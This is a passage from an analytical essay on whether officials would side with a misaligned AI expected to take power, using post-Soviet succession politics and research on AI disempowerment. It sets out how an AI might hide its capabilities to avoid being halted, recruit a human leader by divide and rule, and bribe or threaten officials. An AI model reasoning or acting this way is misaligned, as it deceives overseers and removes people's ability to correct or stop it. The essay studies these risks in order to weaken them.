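### Expecting an AI to win

A few prominent people already say that AI will take over from humanity. *Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment* (Park and Tegmark, 2023) quotes the computer scientist Rich Sutton as saying that "the succession to AI is inevitable" and that people should prepare for it instead of resisting. Sutton thinks the change would be good, and nothing in the remarks suggests he hopes for a reward. Hale's elites, by contrast, join the expected winner whether or not they like him.

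Most experts do not treat an AI takeover as the most likely outcome. The philosopher Simon Goldstein cites a survey of AI researchers in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* in which the median respondent put the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction at 10 per cent or more. The Debrief, a news site, reports that between 38 and 51 per cent of leading researchers give a figure that high. A 10 per cent risk of extinction does not make AI the expected winner, and an AI that killed everyone could not reward its supporters. These are researchers' estimates, and governors or generals may think differently.

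Goldstein expects people to be overconfident. Many doubt that AI systems could ever be real agents, and he thinks they may keep assuming that these systems will always obey. A general who believes this puts the chance of human victory at 100 per cent and has no reason to hedge. Some sceptics reject the whole scenario. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* traces the idea of a superintelligence with its own goals to 1990s science fiction and calls its continuing influence a scandal.

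Elites can act on an expectation that turns out to be wrong, as they did with Primakov. But for now, few seem likely to expect a misaligned AI to win.

### Knowing what others expect, and when

An official who privately expects an AI to win has good reason not to say so, since colleagues may take it as a sign of disloyalty to humanity. A misaligned AI may also have reason to hide its strength.

Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, shows why with a model that treats an AI's preferences as a summary of what it reliably does and makes no claim about its inner life. Suppose people would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable, and such systems are not too common. If V is what an AI gains by continuing to operate and η is the chance that an evaluation exposes its concealment, hiding benefits the AI whenever it gives up less than (1 − η) × V to do so.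 With V at 100 and η at 30 per cent, an AI would hide its abilities if it gave up less than 70 by doing so. In the model, all highly capable systems then hide, including those that share human goals.

The coup plotters Singh describes had to look as if they had already won. An AI that people could still switch off would instead have to look weak, so elites would see little reason to support it. By the time it could safely reveal its strength, it might no longer need their support.

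The lack of a known date also makes it harder for elites to coordinate. Every Russian governor knew when Yeltsin's term would end, but forecasts made in 2026 of when AI will match people at most kinds of work differ by decades. Suppose three generals each plan to court the expected winner two years in advance, but they expect AI to dominate in 2030, 2038 and 2055. The first would make his move in 2028, when the second still expected ten more years of human rule and the third expected 27. Acting alone, he could easily end up in prison.

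A public event, such as a sudden jump in AI capabilities, could make elites' estimates converge, as Russia's 1999 Duma election did. Goldstein argues that such jumps may sometimes happen, especially if AI systems start to improve themselves. But if a jump also made the AI impossible to stop, elites would have as little time to organise as Turkmen officials had when Niyazov died.

Elites would also need to know which AI to join, and no office like the presidency would single one out. Goldstein discusses possible opponents ranging from one superintelligent system to a loose collection of different ones. He suggests that AIs might build a government in stages, starting with strikes against the companies that use them and moving on to shared funds and police forces. Until some such organization existed, an official who wanted to side with AI would not know whom to approach.

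### Rewards, punishments and early loyalty

In *The Digital Gorilla*, Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) argue that some advanced AI systems are already "de facto centers of power" because they shape information and coordinate behaviour on a large scale. A patron's power is more selective. A patron can keep one governor's brother out of prison and ruin another governor's bank. Influencing what millions of people read does not by itself give an AI system that kind of power.

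To act as a patron, an AI would have to track who had helped it and treat them differently from everyone else. This seems technically feasible for a future system. Goldstein imagines AIs pooling money through cryptocurrencies and using cyberattacks to punish other AIs that refuse to cooperate. An AI could presumably use the same tools on people, paying a helpful official or publishing an opponent's private letters. It could do either without holding political office, although it could not match a president's command of police and courts.

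Showing loyalty early would be harder with a misaligned AI than with a human successor, whom a Russian governor could support by signing a public letter. An official could help the AI by giving it network access or blocking an investigation into it, but he might do either through carelessness, so the AI could not be sure he supported it. If the AI was still hiding its goals, asking openly for his help would be dangerous, because he might report it. The official would also risk immediate punishment by human authorities, while any reward would come later.

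The AI would also have little reason to reward most of its supporters well. Mohseni finds that if several identical groups can supply something an AI needs, they undercut one another until each gets only what it would have had without an agreement. Someone with sole control of an important weapon or chip factory could bargain for more. The early supporters worth rewarding would therefore be a few people in critical positions, rather than elites in general.

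### Legal protection for people who refuse

The fifth condition is the one that most clearly fails in established democracies today. An engineer in a country with dependable courts can refuse to help an AI without fearing it the way a post-Soviet magnate feared the president. If the AI tries to take his job or property, he can turn to police and judges who do not answer to it. In a patronal regime, an engineer has less protection from his superiors, but they are still people and may also want to stop the AI.

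The protection could weaken as governments use more AI. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) suggests that AI systems might come to draft and interpret laws and even decide cases. Mohseni points out that laws still need an enforcer once people have lost their bargaining power. If another AI enforced them, people who refused to cooperate would depend on that AI's goals for protection.

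### The credibility of an AI's promises

Participants in an online debate about AI risk have discussed whether it makes sense to side with an AI in the hope of a reward. The discussion began with the question of whether a misaligned AI would do better to help people or other AIs. One writer thought that such an AI would probably expect more from future AIs, because humans are bad at coordinating and keeping promises. The writer then imagined living under an oppressive alien species that was building AI and was no better at coordinating than humanity, and thought they would probably side with the AI systems in the hope of getting something in return.

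Another participant asked why AIs able to make credible promises would need to seize power at all, since they could trade with people under existing law and gradually become dominant while their human partners retired rich. A third replied that an AI planning to take over would be hard to tell apart from one that wanted to coexist peacefully. This participant compared the former to an ageless sociopath who can copy himself and make any promise he likes on the way to power. Such a sociopath might keep small promises while others could still punish him, but that would reveal little about what he would do once they no longer could.

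The third participant's objection is the most damaging when applied to elites. Ilham Aliyev and Berdimuhamedow both turned on people who had helped them, even though they still needed other officials to run their countries. The alien example also concerns someone the present rulers oppress. A general or an oil magnate is doing well under human rule and would want much stronger assurances before risking a change.

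Goldstein uses a standard model of war to explain the difficulty. War destroys things that both sides want, so there should be some peaceful division that both prefer. If each side has an even chance of winning and war destroys a fifth of the resources, each can expect only 40 per cent of the original resources from fighting. Both sides would therefore prefer any division that gives each of them more than 40 per cent.

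A shift in power can make such a bargain impossible. Suppose humans and an AI have 100 units to divide now and another 100 later, and a war now would destroy a fifth of both. Humans have an 80 per cent chance of winning a war now, so fighting is worth 128 units to them (0.8 × 0.8 × 200). If they wait, the AI will be certain to win a later war and could keep 80 of the later units even after the destruction, so it will leave humans no more than 20. Even if it gives them all 100 units now, they end up with at most 120. To make peace worthwhile, the AI would have to promise them at least 28 of the later units, but by then nothing could make it keep that promise.

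An official who helps an AI to power faces the same problem on a smaller scale. Goldstein limits his argument to AI with roughly human-level power, because a much stronger system would risk almost nothing by fighting humanity. The official's position looks worse with such a system, since it would risk even less by letting down a single supporter.

In Mohseni's model, an indifferent AI would give up at most 1 − θ of its resources to keep human cooperation, where θ is the fraction of its full output that it could produce without people. An AI that could produce 70 per cent of its output alone would give up no more than 30 per cent of its resources, and one that could produce everything alone would give up nothing.

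A misaligned AI might still reward old supporters if its goals included some concern for them. Supporting a few hundred people would take very little of a powerful AI's resources, but Mohseni notes in a discussion of growth that this does not give an indifferent AI a reason to do it. Competition could also favour AIs that give less away. In the model, versions of an AI that keep more resources spread faster. Suppose some versions leave people 20 per cent and others leave them nothing. If monitors catch half of the versions that leave nothing and take 30 per cent of what they hold, the expected penalty is 15 per cent, which is less than the 20 per cent the other versions give up, so the versions that leave nothing spread. By the same reasoning, an AI that rewarded its former helpers would be at a disadvantage against one that did not, though only a slight one if the helpers were few.

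Some methods may make an AI's promises easier to trust. Center on Long-Term Risk's *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, which is mainly about agreements between AIs, mentions tools for inspecting a system's internals and extra training to change its goals. If these methods became reliable, an AI's promise might be more credible than that of an heir such as Ilham Aliyev, whom nobody could inspect this way. But the supporter would have to examine the right system, understand what he found and be sure that later versions would honour the agreement. Mohseni adds that any device for binding an AI may have to work even after the AI can outthink the people enforcing it.

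### When joining the AI pays

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much depends on trust. Suppose that joining an AI instead of resisting it is worth 30 to an official if the AI wins and keeps its word, and costs him 20 if humans win. If the AI wins and breaks its word, he ends up no better or worse off than if he had resisted. Let p be the chance that the AI wins and k the chance that it then keeps its word. Joining pays if:

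p × k × 30 > (1 − p) × 20

| Chance that the AI keeps its word | Joining pays if the chance of AI victory is above |
|---|---|
| 100 per cent | 40 per cent |
| 50 per cent | 57 per cent |
| 10 per cent | 87 per cent |
| 0 | Never |

The official's estimate of p depends partly on what he expects other officials to do. Suppose he puts k at 50 per cent. If he thinks his colleagues will resist, he may give the AI a 45 per cent chance of winning, too low for him to join. If he thinks they will join, he may give it 70 per cent and join too. His colleagues reason the same way, so either expectation can come true, as with the ten networks deciding whether to back an heir.

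But as an AI grows stronger and less dependent on people, it becomes more likely to win and has less reason to keep its promises, so it would probably become less reliable. The next table uses the same payoffs to follow an AI through three stages.

| Stage | Chance that the AI wins | Chance that it keeps its word | Chance of victory needed | Does joining pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It depends heavily on people | 30 per cent | 80 per cent | 45 per cent | No |
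| It still needs some people | 60 per cent | 50 per cent | 57 per cent | Yes |
| It needs almost nobody | 90 per cent | 5 per cent | 93 per cent | No |

If this pattern is right, elites would be most tempted to join the AI in the middle period, when it is likely to win but still needs help. This is an inference from invented figures. The middle period might also never come, because if trust fell early enough, elites would have no incentive to join at any stage.

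The AI could also use threats. Suppose it offered no rewards but would make resisters 10 units worse off than people who had joined. Joining would then be the better choice whenever the AI's chance of winning was above two-thirds. But the AI might have little reason to carry out the threat after winning. A human patron punishes a disloyal magnate partly to frighten the others, and an AI that no longer needed people would not have that reason. Resisters might still suffer more than others simply because they were fighting it.

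### Giving up without joining

Expecting an AI to win could weaken resistance to it even if nobody trusted it. Park and Tegmark model a conflict between a movement to stop AI from replacing people and a movement to deploy it freely. Both sides in their model are human, but the same calculation would apply if one side were an AI.

The first movement has m parts and the second has n. They fight a series of battles, each of which moves the front line one step, until one side has lost all its ground. In the simplest version, s is the second movement's total strength relative to the first, and r = s × m ÷ n. The first movement's chance of winning is then:

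q = (1 − r^m) ÷ (1 − r^(m + n)), or m ÷ (m + n) if r equals 1

Suppose the second movement is four times as strong as the first but divided into ten parts. The first has a 60 per cent chance of winning if it is united, 39 per cent if it splits in two, and about 0.1 per cent if it splits into five.

Uniting requires a sacrifice from each member, and any member can veto it. Suppose a member values victory at 50 and the sacrifice at 5. Joining the two halves of a divided movement raises its chance of winning by 21 percentage points, which is worth almost 11 to him, so he agrees. If he believes that the other side is twenty times as strong, he expects even a united movement to win only about once in two thousand attempts. Uniting then seems almost worthless to him, so he refuses. Park and Tegmark call such members defeatists and use the term collaborationists for those who think they would benefit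 if the other side won.

Defeatists give up because they believe resistance is hopeless, so they need no promise from an AI and do not have to show it loyalty. This makes mass passivity more plausible than mass defection, especially among people an AI would not bother to recruit.

Park and Tegmark support their model with historical examples and quotations from AI executives. One example is Keep America Beautiful, an anti-litter campaign that packaging companies helped create and that drew attention away from how much packaging they produced. The example shows that a powerful industry can divide its critics, but it does not test how generals or ministers would behave if they expected an AI to win.

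### Joining a person who relies on an AI

A misaligned AI could avoid many of these difficulties by working through an ambitious person. Davidson calls this "divide and rule", in which an AI offers people chances to increase their power and gains influence as they accept. He compares it with the Spanish conquest of the Americas, in which Hernán Cortés defeated the much larger Aztec Empire with help from peoples who resented its rule.

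Elites would then see a president or company head, not an AI, as the expected successor. He could announce his ambitions, accept pledges of support and hand out jobs. Officials would know whom to join and would not knowingly have to trust a machine's promises. Hale's mechanism would probably have its strongest effect here, because elites would be responding to a familiar kind of patron.

The leader might be mistaken about who was in charge. Participants in a discussion of Davidson's work pointed out that someone attempting a coup would have to rely heavily on AI because most people would oppose him, and that he would struggle to find people to supervise it. He might also deploy systems without proper safeguards or follow plans he did not fully understand. One participant thought that if the AI helped him win and then left him in power, this would be evidence it was following his wishes. Another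 answered that a misaligned AI might also keep him in power because a human leader was still useful, for example in dealing with other countries.

His supporters would find it even harder to tell. A minister could make a sensible choice between two human rivals and still help a misaligned AI gain power.

### Losing power without a successor

*Gradual Disempowerment* describes how people could lose power more slowly, without a coup or any coordinated attempt by AI systems to seize it. Kulveit and colleagues argue that rulers' need for workers, taxpayers and soldiers protects ordinary citizens, who would lose this protection if AI did most of the work. Countries that rely on oil revenue offer a partial precedent, since rulers who do not depend on taxes tend to be less responsive to the public.

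Competition would push organisations to hand more decisions to AI. A company that insisted on human control of every important decision could lose business to a faster competitor that let AI decide. Governments would face similar pressure from rival states. Kulveit and colleagues think people might notice the change and still fail to stop it, because companies that profited from automation could use their wealth to influence politicians and public opinion.

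If a company expects AI to do its accounting in five years, it has less reason to train accountants now, and students have less reason to choose the profession. The resulting shortage makes the company more dependent on AI. Kulveit and colleagues call this "anticipatory disinvestment".

It resembles Hale's mechanism in that an expectation helps bring about what people expect. But the company is responding to future costs, not trying to please a future ruler. It needs no promise from an AI, and if it chose wrongly, it would lose its assets only through ordinary competition. People could still lose much of their influence even if none of the five conditions held.

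Elites might not see a misaligned AI becoming dominant. In *The Chancellor Trap*, Niu (2026) draws on the institutions of imperial China to argue that rulers can lose real control to the administration that works in their name. When AI helps officials make decisions, failures may be less likely to reach the public even if the underlying risks have not fallen. Opponents would then lack the kind of public event that has united elites against rulers elsewhere.

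The argument for gradual disempowerment rests on incentives and historical comparisons, so it is hard to say how far the process would go. Mohseni mentions that it could halt if new tasks for people kept appearing. AI would then still need people, who would keep some bargaining power.

### What would weaken the effect

Governments could deter defection by punishing it more heavily. In the earlier example, raising the penalty for joining the losing side from 20 to 40 would raise the threshold from 57 to 73 per cent when the AI has an even chance of keeping its word. But harsh penalties could backfire, because a person who had already helped an AI would have less reason to stop, much like Yeltsin's associates in 1999. Offering leniency to anyone who confessed early would give such a person a way out.

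Mohseni thinks agreements with AI systems would work best if people made them while they could still halt the transition to more independent systems. Goldstein suggests capping increases in AI capabilities, which would reduce the shift in power that makes promises hard to trust. Mohseni also warns against deciding whether to halt an AI based only on its capabilities, since this encourages it to hide them.

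Better methods of checking an AI's promises could help humanity reach a peaceful agreement with a powerful AI, but they could also help a corrupt official decide that a bribe from the AI was safe to accept. Governments would therefore have reason to control who could negotiate with such a system and to make any agreement public.

Davidson's argument about divide and rule suggests that ordinary limits on political power are a useful precaution. If courts, legislators and military officers can stop a leader from taking power illegally, an AI has less to offer him. The same precaution can apply to people in critical positions. An AI can bargain with one person who controls a weapon or a data centre, but if access requires the consent of several people who watch one another, each has less to offer the AI and is more likely to be caught.
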